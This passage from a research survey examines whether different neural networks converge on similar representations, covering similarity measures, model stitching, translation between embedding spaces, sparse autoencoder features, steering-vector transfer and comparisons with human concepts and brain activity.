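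*Convergence Without Understanding* reports that, across 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems, the average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. The paper concludes that much of the similarity among language models comes from their architecture, and that training makes them less similar.

The CKA scores should be read with caution because the measure has known biases. With 800 inputs and 3,000 neurons, two unrelated representations would score about 0.79 if their variance were spread evenly. Training often concentrates variance in fewer directions, which lowers this chance score, so trained models could score lower than untrained ones even if they had more in common. The neighbour score doesn't have this bias, but it was also higher for untrained models. They shared 59% of an input's five nearest neighbours, compared with 44%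 for trained models and 0.6% expected by chance.

The high neighbour score probably reflects the wording of the problems. An untrained transformer spreads its attention almost evenly, so the vector at its final position is roughly an average of the random vectors for the words in the problem. Problems with similar wording will be close together in any such network. The 800 problems came from four benchmarks with different styles, which would make this grouping easy. The comparison shows that a high similarity score between language models is not by itself evidence of shared concepts. It doesn't show how much of the trained models' similarity comes from architecture, because training may have replaced similarity based on wording with similarity based on something else.

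Architecture seems to matter among trained models too. In the comparison of four language models, the three that read text only from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with the fourth, which reads in both directions. Architecture predicted CKA better than the developer or the source of the training data did. But neighbour overlap did not show this split, so the result may depend on the measure.

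Shared wording or architecture doesn't easily explain why vision and language models have similar representations. A picture and its caption have no pixels or words in common, so two untrained networks would be unlikely to give them matching neighbours.

### Shared tasks and training objectives

*Convergence Without Understanding* found that models' representations were more similar overall on problems that most of the models failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830). Neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard problems. These results are the opposite of what we would expect if competence made models alike. The difference was clear for science questions and common misconceptions but negligible for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The paper suggests that models that succeed at arithmetic must work similarly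 because there are few correct ways to do it. This would fit the argument that demanding tasks leave fewer solutions, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

Bangachev and colleagues looked for properties that predict agreement across 435 pairs of representations. Two text models tended to agree more than a text model and an image model. Agreement was also higher when both models were recent and when even the model with less training data had a lot of it. These properties tend to occur together, so the analysis can't separate their effects.

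Controlled experiments can do so. Shi and colleagues analysed two contrastive objectives in a small mathematical model. With unlimited data, if one learner places two inputs at a squared distance $D$, the other places them at

$$2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

where $t$ is a fixed setting of the model. The function always increases, so the learners agree on the order of all distances while disagreeing about their sizes. In simulations, no pair of learners agreed on the complete order of distances among eight test inputs with up to about 270 million examples, but 94 of 96 pairs did with about 17 billion. Image networks trained with the same two objectives on 500,000 pictures did not follow the theory. All 64 pairs failed a test of agreement about neighbours that the researchers had set in advance.

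Models trained on the same objective may still learn different representations. Shi and colleagues also trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. Without weight decay, the geometry of the compressed layer depended on the random starting weights, and none of the 48 pairs of runs at any finite sample size passed the tests for neighbours or CKA. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples on. In Ziyin and Chuang's work, weight decay instead breaks the match between two networks. The two results are compatible because Ziyin and Chuang's networks receive differently transformed inputs and these autoencoders do not.

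### The structure of the world

The Platonic explanation would gain support if models agreed despite differences in their data, architecture and task. One possible test is to compare audio models with language models. Huh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ngo and Kim, which found that a linear map roughly aligns the representations of the two. But people choose what to record and how to describe it, as they do with pictures, so this test has the same weakness.

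Scientific models are a better test, because physics determines more of what they must predict. Interatomic potentials, for example, are networks that estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms, and Shi and colleagues describe two studies of them that seem to conflict. In 2025, Edamadaka and colleagues found that two of these networks, Orb-v3 and MACE, were strongly aligned, and that networks became more like the most accurate one as their errors decreased. In 2026, Li and Walsh compared the neighbours of individual atoms in the networks' representations, and found almost no overlap between Orb-v3 and a group of networks that included MACE.

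Edamadaka and colleagues averaged each network's features over a whole structure and used a version of CKA restricted to shared neighbours, while Li and Walsh compared single atoms. Networks could represent the same materials as similar and still represent each atom differently. The two studies also used different materials, and Edamadaka and colleagues based their trend on uncalibrated scores, so nobody can yet tell which difference matters. Even fully matching representations could result from the task that all these networks learn.

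The surveys therefore don't separate the effect of the world's structure from other causes of convergence. Agreement between vision and language models is the hardest result to explain by architecture or wording, but shared human data could plausibly explain it.

### Similarity and what a representation is about

A philosophical objection would remain even if the measurements were perfect. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept that models may develop similar structures but deny that this shows what the structures represent. They rely on Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose an internal state activates whenever a dog is in view, and occasionally when a horse is in view in poor light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, it might correctly represent "dog, or horse in poor light", or it might represent the pattern of light that dogs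 usually produce. Correlations between the state and its causes can't show which of these is right, and finding the same correlations in a second network doesn't help.

One influential response is that content depends on function, so a state represents whatever it is supposed to help the system respond to. In the original versions of this view, functions come from evolution, which seems to exclude neural networks. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment illustrates the difficulty. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact copy of a man, with all his internal organisation but none of his history. The philosopher Nicholas Shea answers that Swampman's states would at first have no settled content but could acquire it as he learned from success and failure. If learning can provide functions in this way, training might do so for a network. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers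 should study what a network's activations do in a task, as well as how similar they are to another network's.

*Convergence Without Understanding* describes a linear classifier that predicts from one model's activations whether that model's answer will be correct. When the researchers applied it to another model, it was right 66% of the time. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the models share a little information about correctness. But removing that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers, so a state that two models share may have little role in what either does.

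The theory of natural latents avoids part of Fodor's problem because it defines a latent by what it explains about the observables, but it treats latents that determine each other as equivalent. If every dog in the data produces a characteristic pattern of light, and nothing else does, then "dog" and "dog-like pattern" are the same latent for both Alice and Bob. The two differ only when the models' observations include something like a realistic dog statue, which produces the pattern but isn't a dog.

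## Translating between models and matching single features

Similarity scores measure whether two networks arrange inputs alike, but not whether one network can use what the other has learned. To test that, researchers join the two networks, translate one's representations into the other's, or look for one's features inside the other.

### Joining two networks

Model stitching joins one model's frozen early layers to another's later layers through a trained connecting layer. According to Klabunde and colleagues, this layer in image networks is generally a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same linear map at every position in the image. Experimenters then compare the combined network's performance on new inputs with that of an intact network. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, call the shortfall the stitching penalty. They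 require the connecting layer to be simple, because a powerful one could learn to turn any representation into any other.

Even a simple connecting layer can make two networks look more alike than they are. In the earlier example of four photographs, suppose Bob's later layers tell cats from dogs by the first number alone, which is −3 for cats and 3 for dogs. A connecting layer trained on this task can multiply Alice's first number by 100 and discard her second. Every cat then reaches Bob's later layers as (−100, 0). Bob's early layers never produce such a vector, but his later layers classify it correctly and very confidently.

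In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) connected a late layer of one small convolutional network to a much earlier layer of another and still got high accuracy. They suggest that the connecting layer finds a representation that differs from the one the second network's later layers normally receive but gives similar results.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) contrasts this kind of training with direct matching, which ignores the task and fits the connecting layer to Bob's activations. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are tables of the two networks' activations for the same inputs, a linear connecting layer $T$ minimises

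$$\lVert R_A T - R_B\rVert_F^2$$

For the four photographs, this recovers the true conversion, which multiplies Alice's first number by 3 and divides her second by 3. Direct matching therefore tests for a linear map between whole representations. Training on the task is a weaker, one-way test, and most well-known stitching successes used it.

Stitching ten models in every combination would take 90 maps, one for each ordered pair. *Multi-Way Representation Alignment* (2026) instead fits one map per model into a shared space, so ten are enough. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) tested whether a shared space for five models could be used to match one model's activations for a new input with another's. In the middle layers, matches made through the shared space were correct 26% to 40% of the time, compared with 56% to 67%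 for separate maps between each pair and about 3% for chance. The shared space worked better than pairwise maps only at the final layer. Two models may therefore share structure in their middle layers that the other three lack. The shared space also has fewer dimensions than the original activations, which could explain some of the gap.

### Describing inputs by their distance from landmarks

In 2022 Moschella and colleagues proposed a way to avoid training a connecting layer. They choose a set of inputs, called anchors, that both networks process, and describe every other input by its similarity to each anchor. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, writes this relative representation of an input $z$ as

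$$r(z) = [\cos(E(z), E(a_1)), \dots, \cos(E(z), E(a_k))]$$

where $E$ is the network's representation and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors. If Alice's and Bob's networks place inputs at the same angles to one another, they give each input the same relative representation. A classifier trained on Bob's relative representations then works on Alice's without further training.

Rotating a network's representation or scaling it uniformly leaves these cosines unchanged, but stretching one axis changes them. If the photograph of the dog by day is an anchor, the photograph of the cat by day has a cosine similarity to it of 0.8 in Alice's network and −0.8 in Bob's. The classifier would fail on these photographs even though a linear map relates the two networks exactly. So when relative representations transfer, this is evidence of a closer match than linear stitching requires.

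### Translating text embeddings without pairs

All the methods so far need inputs that both networks have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, dropped this requirement for text embeddings, the vectors that search engines and other systems use to represent passages of text. They imagine an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings without the texts or the model that produced them. The attacker can embed other texts with a different model and try to translate the stolen vectors into that model's space.

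Jha and colleagues' method, vec2vec, converts each model's embeddings into a shared space and from there into either model's own space. It trains on one set of embeddings from each model, with no text in common, using four losses:

- Adversarial loss: a second network learns to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator trains to make them indistinguishable.
- Reconstruction: an embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own model's space should return nearly unchanged.
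- Cycle consistency: the same should hold after a trip through the other model's space.
- Vector space preservation: the relationships between pairs of embeddings should survive translation.

These losses don't depend on what the texts mean, so the method works only if the set of embeddings has a distinctive shape. Alice's network represents the four photographs as the corners of a rectangle. If Bob's network were an exact copy of hers, a translator could swap every cat with a dog and get the same losses as the correct translator, because a rectangle is its own mirror image. If a translator succeeds without paired examples, that is therefore strong evidence that the two models share an irregular geometry.

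Jha and colleagues tested all 20 translations among five embedding models by checking whether each passage's translated vector was closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others. It was closer for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the translation. Six of the translations show little because they connect three models built on the same network, BERT, whose embeddings matched at least 99% of the time without translation. The results for the other 14 are more impressive because the untranslated embeddings almost never matched.

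The translators were trained on questions and Wikipedia passages, but they also worked well on tweets. Among 800 tweets, 13 of the 14 harder translations found the right match at least 80% of the time. For medical records, the same 14 translations found the right match only 1% to 60% of the time, which is still far above chance (about 0.01%). Translation into the space of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, succeeded at most 35% of the time. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy within a fixed training period, compared with 14 of 15 for a related pair. In the main experiments, Jha and colleagues reported the best of several starts.

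Dar soon found a simpler method. It groups each model's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two models by how similar each is to the other clusters from its own model. It uses the matched cluster centres as anchors to compute relative representations, and repeats these steps 30 times to reduce errors. It then pairs each of Alice's embeddings with the average of the 50 in Bob's set that have the most similar relative representations, fits a rotation to these approximate pairs, and refines the rotation. The method takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics card. For all 20 translations, it found the right match at least 96% of the time.

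A near-rotation is enough to identify the right passage, but the translated vectors still differ from their targets. After Dar removed each model's average embedding, the cosine similarity between translated and target vectors was only 0.49 to 0.71. Jha and colleagues report values of 0.74 to 0.92, but they kept the averages, which make all of a model's embeddings look more alike.

### From pictures to captions

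vec2vec does not extend to models of different modalities. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, found that it did little better than chance between image networks and text models. Their own method, GeoWarP, starts from matched clusters as Dar's does. It then alternates between finding the best one-to-one assignment of images to captions and fitting the best rotation for that assignment. The result is a coarse translation that often gets the general subject right but seldom the exact caption.

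Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, improved on this by pooling models. They combined the results of seven image networks on one set of photographs into a single space, and the results of three text models on a set of unrelated captions into another. They then fitted one rotation between the two spaces. The table compares the methods over 21 pairs of models and five random seeds. The error is the average share of captions that rank ahead of a photograph's true caption, so random ranking would give 0.5. A fit fails if its error exceeds 0.05.

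| Method | Average error | Failed fits | Accuracy at classifying images by class name |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2vec | 0.478 | 105 of 105 | 3.2% |
| Dar's method | 0.230 | 102 of 105 | 6.2% |
| GeoWarP | 0.146 | 68 of 105 | 10.9% |
| Pooled models | 0.010 | 0 of 105 | 19.6% |
| Rotation fitted to true pairs | 0.004 | 0 of 105 | 24.7% |

The pooled spaces had a CKA of 0.73, higher than that of any individual pair of an image network and a text model. We would expect this if each model combines a common structure with its own quirks, since pooling averages out the quirks. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so this evidence has the same weakness as the surveys behind the Platonic representation hypothesis.

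Pooling did not help with radiology images or molecules. A rotation fitted to true pairs gave errors of 0.15 and 0.056, so a reasonable translation existed in both cases. Without pairs, the error was about 0.5, and the wrong translations scored higher on the method's objective than the right ones, so searching further with that objective would not have helped. This is an example of Quine's problem, in which two systems can be reconciled but nothing in the systems themselves shows how.

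### Neurons and sparse features

A translation between two models' whole representations does not show that the models divide those representations into the same concepts. The most direct test is to look for single neurons that respond alike. In 2023, Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta neurons" for shared concepts in separately trained vision models. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1% to 5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs across models. Such low rates are not surprising, since even the theorems that guarantee a linear map between representations allow the map to mix the axes.

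A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers now mostly compare the features of sparse autoencoders. Two models' features are directions in different spaces, so they can't be compared directly by angle. In 2024, Lan and colleagues instead ran the same text through several language models and matched each feature to the one in another model whose activity correlated with it best. The matched features also had similar overall geometry, which supports the idea of universal features but doesn't show how many features match. Wang and colleagues later identified corresponding features in a transformer and in Mamba, a recurrent language model.

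### One model, two autoencoders

Such comparisons assume that an autoencoder finds the features a model really has. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two autoencoders on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both received the same activations in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Each had about 32,000 features. Each feature has an encoder direction, which is used to detect it in the activations, and a decoder direction, which is used to write it back.

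Paulo and Belrose matched features one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features met this threshold, compared with 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

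The amount of overlap depends on the autoencoder's design, size and training time. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its autoencoders were robust to the random seed, and Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies of GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in common. Those studies used smaller autoencoders, which penalised the total activity of all features. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the newer TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features for each input. They found that the older design was more stable, that larger autoencoders overlapped less, and that longer training increased the overlap.

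Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that fail to reappear matter little. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared across runs. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features tended to detect word fragments or punctuation. They were also active less often, so Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four of them for every stable one. Deleting the unstable features still harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting the stable ones did.

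They also argue that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same region. Suppose a model represents wind direction as a point on a circle. One autoencoder might cover the circle with features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest pairs are 60° apart, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no feature counts as shared although both autoencoders describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues support this argument by showing that unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces. But those subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, so they would overlap considerably even by chance.

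### Whether the models differ or the tool does

A poor match between Alice's features and Bob's could therefore mean that their models have different concepts or that the autoencoders are unstable. To tell these apart, an experimenter can train several autoencoders on each model and match their features the same way within each model and between the two. Agreement within a model is roughly a ceiling on the agreement we can expect between models. The table gives some hypothetical results.

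| Features matched within each model | Features matched between models | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 73% | The models agree about as closely as the tool can detect |
| 75% | 30% | The models probably differ |
| 30% | 28% | The tool is too unstable to detect most differences |

The experimenter can then focus on features that reappear in nearly all of Alice's autoencoders and in none of Bob's. Bob's model may still contain the information in these features. If a linear classifier can predict from Bob's raw activations when Alice's feature is active, his model contains the information and his autoencoders divided it differently. Untrained networks are another useful control because Heap and colleagues found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised transformers can also produce features with plausible explanations.

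Feature splitting also complicates one-to-one matching. A small autoencoder might have one bird feature where a larger one has separate features for songbirds, seabirds and birds of prey. If those three directions are at right angles and the bird feature points along their average, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$. At a threshold of 0.7, all four features would count as unmatched, even though a bird is present whenever any of the three narrow features is active. A fairer test would let one feature match a group, as in Eisenstat's theory of almost perfect condensation when only one person's latents are well separated.

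In a related failure called absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a feature for words that start with L may stay inactive on "lion" because a more specific feature already covers that word. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption explains most of the differences between seeds, since absorption tends to get worse with longer training, while the overlap between seeds increases.

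### Training one autoencoder on several models

Crosscoders avoid the matching step. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced them in 2024 as sparse autoencoders that read activations from several layers or models at once. A single list of feature activities $f_i$ must reconstruct both Alice's activations and Bob's, with a separate direction for each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The loss is

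$$\lVert a^A - \hat a^A\rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert\right)$$

where $\hat a^A$ and $\hat a^B$ are the reconstructions and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours low activity. If both of a feature's directions have substantial length, the models share the feature. If one has almost no length, the feature appears to belong to one model only.

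That appearance can be misleading, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in 2025 when they compared a language model with its chat-tuned version. Suppose a feature contributes an amount $s$ to a model's activations whenever it is active. If the penalty has weight $\lambda$, the loss is lowest when the crosscoder reconstructs only $s - \lambda/2$ of that amount, or nothing if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a feature with strength 1 in Alice's model and 0.2 in Bob's is reconstructed as 0.75 for Alice and 0 for Bob, so it looks exclusive to Alice's model. Minder and colleagues reduced this problem by using a version of TopK instead of the penalty. Crosscoders also start from random weights, so a feature that looks exclusive in one run needs checking in others.

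### Moving probes and steering directions

Researchers can also test a concept by using it in another model. A probe is a direction $w$ whose score $w \cdot h$ indicates whether a concept is present in the activations $h$. Experimenters add a steering direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance to make its answers more positive.

Moving the two between models requires different calculations. Let $h_B \approx M h_A + b$ be a linear map from Alice's activations to Bob's, and $h_A \approx N h_B + c$ a map back. Steering changes Alice's activations by some amount $\delta$, which corresponds to a change of $M\delta$ in Bob's. A probe must give Bob's activations the score that Alice's would get, and

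$$w \cdot h_A \approx w \cdot (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

so the probe becomes $N^\top w$. For the four photographs, the direction (1, 1) in Alice's network becomes (3, 1/3) for steering but (1/3, 3) as a probe. The two results are the same only if the map is a rotation, apart from a change of scale.

Early tests moved directions between models of different sizes from one family. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took directions that make Gemma 2 2B reply in a particular language and moved them to the 9B version. The moved directions worked about as well as the larger model's own for some languages and had almost no effect for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) instead fitted its map to the output vectors of the two models' tokens, the $g(y)$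 in the softmax formula. Directions from smaller Llama 3 models usually changed the 8B model's answers in much the same way as the 8B model's own directions. Some success is to be expected, though, because models in one family tend to have similar training data and designs.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made a harder comparison between models from three companies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted maps between the models on neutral sentences, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. Testing both concepts on all six ordered pairs of models gave twelve cases. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the receiving model's own probe. Transferred steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 cases.

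Those figures make the difference between probes and steering look more certain than it is. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The receiving models' own probes were also close to perfect, which makes differences in accuracy look smaller. On a scale that corrects for this, transferred probes kept 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine cases. The maps fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than any difference between the models.

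Even within one model, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best changed behaviour. Steering along the best probe's direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. A claim that two models share a direction for truthfulness therefore needs to specify whether that direction is used to detect truthfulness or to steer the model.

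*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses a stricter test of steering. It fits a rotation on one set of concepts, then steers with other concepts that share no word stems with the first set. It compares the results with steering along random directions and with a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs, because a strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model does.

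Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that if the later layers barely respond to small changes along a direction $v_0$, adding $v_0$ to a steering vector barely alters its effect. Alice's translated direction could therefore work in Bob's model even if it differs greatly from Bob's own, so a large angle between the two would not show that the models have different concepts.

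## Comparisons with human concepts and brains

Networks could converge on the same concepts even if people don't use those concepts. Human-compatibility is therefore a separate part of the hypothesis, and psychologists had collected data suitable for testing it decades before large language models existed.

### Categories

In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch, and later Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, asked people how well various items fit a category. Most people think a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, Soffer and colleagues digitised three of these datasets, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with the vectors that more than 40 language models use for the same words.

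The researchers sorted each model's vectors into as many clusters as people had categories, using k-means, a standard algorithm. Their main measure of agreement is 0 at chance and 1 when the groupings are identical. Every model beat chance, averaging about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector based on the words near it, did about as well as modern language models. Much of the agreement may therefore come from fairly simple patterns of word use.

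The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked the members of a category, such as "robin" and "penguin", by how close a model's vector for each was to its vector for the category word, "bird", and compared this ranking with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models that predict the next token. The layers that separated categories best matched people's ratings especially poorly. However, closeness to the category word is only an indirect measure, and a model could encode typicality in some other way.

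To measure how efficiently a set of categories summarises its items, Shani and colleagues add two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category $C$ reveals about which item $X$ it is. For eight items, this is 0 bits if they all share one category, 1 bit if they form two categories of four, and 3 bits if each has its own. The second term, distortion, is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre $\bar e_c$ of its category. Broad categories lower the first term and raise the second. The parameter $\beta$, which Shani and colleagues set to 1, determines their relative weight. The models' clusters had a lower total than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively,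 while people keep apparently inefficient detail that helps them reason flexibly.

This comparison favours the models because the formula measures distortion in a model's own space, and k-means forms clusters with low distortion in that space. If a model's vector for "penguin" lies among the fish, k-means will put penguins with fish, and classing them as birds will count as inefficient. Human categories could do badly by this measure even if they suited people's own representations perfectly. The typicality results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that models miss finer distinctions.

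Other researchers have concluded nearly the opposite about people, that their categories are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) start from this evidence in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, which studies colour names. They found that larger models trained to follow instructions named colours more efficiently and closer to English usage. They also had models learn random colour vocabularies from examples, then used each round's answers as the next round's examples. The vocabularies became more efficient over time, as they do with people, but most models settled on very simple ones. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the range of complexity seen in humans.

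Imel and Zaslavsky use a different standard from Shani and colleagues, and their study is not a direct reply. Shani and colleagues had no outside measure of what a category ought to preserve, so they used closeness in the model's space. The two groups may therefore disagree about efficiency more than about human concepts. A similar difference in standards may explain why Shani and colleagues found no correlation between their score and a model's performance on a general knowledge test, while *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that models closer to optimal compression do better on benchmarks. *Learning is Forgetting* measures how well models compress their training text for predicting what comes next, whereas Shani and colleagues measured how models group nouns.

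### The odd one out

Similarity judgements can reveal distinctions that category labels leave out. The THINGS database contains pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, and researchers have collected 4.7 million judgements in which a person sees three of the pictures and picks the odd one out. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes how to get the same judgement from a network by finding the two images with the most similar representations and choosing the third. Random guessing would match a person's choice a third of the time. No network can be expected to match more than 67.22% of the time, because that is how often people agree with one another, according to *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

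To find out why someone makes these choices, researchers give each object $i$ a list $x_i$ of weights on a few dozen dimensions, none of them negative. They fit the weights so that the probability of pairing $i$ with $j$, and leaving out $k$, is

$$\frac{e^{x_i \cdot x_j}}{e^{x_i \cdot x_j} + e^{x_i \cdot x_k} + e^{x_j \cdot x_k}}$$

Suppose the objects are a lemon, a banana and a fire engine, and the only dimension is "food", with a weight of 1.5 for each fruit and 0 for the fire engine. The fire engine is then the odd one out with a probability of about 83%. A network whose only dimension was "yellow" could make the same choice. But given a lemon, a strawberry and a yellow taxi, a person would probably leave out the taxi, while the network would leave out the strawberry.

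In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found that people and VGG-16, an image classifier, made the same choice on the basis of different dimensions in a sizeable share of cases. The researchers simulated 20 million choices by VGG-16 and extracted 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55, and the best-matched dimensions correlated at up to 0.80. But most of the human dimensions concerned what an object is, while the network's were more often about how it looks, or a mixture of the two. The network's closest match to the human "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh.

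Language models have the opposite bias. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 the 4.7 million questions using written descriptions of the objects, and asked Gemini Pro Vision the same questions using pictures. They extracted 66 dimensions from each model and compared them with 66 from people.

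| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that correlate above 0.4 with a human one | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 | – |
| Accuracy at sorting objects into 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions needed per object to explain nearly all choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |
| Match with patterns in brain scans, relative to the human dimensions | about 60% | about 85% | 100% |

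People had dimensions for red, white, black and tubular things that the models lacked. The models separated some categories that people merged, such as vegetables and other food. Both models date from 2023, so newer ones may differ. Still, the classifier relied too much on appearance and the text model too little, which suggests that mismatches with people depend on a model's input. *Large language models without grounding recover non sensorimotor* supports this with ratings of about 4,442 words. Models were most like people on aspects of meaning unrelated to the senses or movement, less so on sensory aspects, and least on those involving movement. Models also trained on images were closer to people on visual aspects.

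The agreement between people and language models is also weak evidence for natural abstractions, because people wrote the training text. GPT-3.5 even received descriptions of the objects from dictionaries and Wikipedia.

Results depend on whether researchers examine a model's answers or its activations. For Qwen2-VL, a model that handles images and text, Du and colleagues found that the similarities implied by its answers had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, compared with 0.42 for similarities between its internal vectors. For the text model Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models' judgements of sentences resembled people's more than the structure of their representations did. Human-like answers are therefore not enough to show that a model is organised in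 a human-like way.

### Shared dimensions and brain activity

If concepts are natural, the ones that many networks share should also be the ones people use. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, tested this with 162 vision models and 22,248 images from the THINGS dataset. They broke each model's table of image similarities into 50 dimensions, each a list of weights on the images, and matched these one-to-one with the dimensions of every other model. A dimension's universality is the average squared cosine between its weights and those of its matches, corrected for chance.

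The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, whereas repeated analyses of the same model agree at about 0.84. Human raters who looked at the highest-weighted images found no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. They judged 80% of the most universal dimensions to be wholly or partly about kinds of object, such as food or animals.

Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted people's odd-one-out choices (a correlation of 0.76 across models) and the activity of neurons in a high-level visual area of two macaques (0.74). When Mahner and colleagues split each model's dimensions in half, the universal half matched 42% of human choices and the other half 37%. Shared human culture can't explain the macaques' neural responses, because monkeys have no language and never learned the labels in image datasets. But the models learned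 mostly from people's photographs, and macaques and people inherited similar visual systems from a common ancestor.

The less universal dimensions contributed just as much to the models' similarity structure as the universal ones. A model can therefore share human concepts and also represent much that people would not recognise. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were, which goes against the idea that better models automatically converge.

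Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, had already found that the dimensions networks share are the ones that best match human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its overall similarity to the brain. A post about the paper (*universal dimensions of visual representation*) calls this some of the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result is good evidence that networks and brains share some broad structure. But an overall similarity score mostly reflects the biggest differences among images, so a few dimensions could account for it without representing any concept as specific as "tree".

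Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the vision model DINOv3 from scratch to find out what makes a network resemble the brain (*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*). They fitted a linear map from each network's activations to brain responses to the same pictures, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual responses to new pictures. This tests for a linear correspondence in one direction, from network to brain.

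For the largest model, the average correlation across the brain locations analysed was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it, with a peak of about 0.45 at the best location. The average reached half its final value after only 2% of training. The match with early visual areas developed first, and the match with the distant prefrontal cortex took much longer. Across four smaller versions, the average rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Larger networks also have wider representations, which give the linear map more inputs, so even this small gain may not mean that their concepts are more human.

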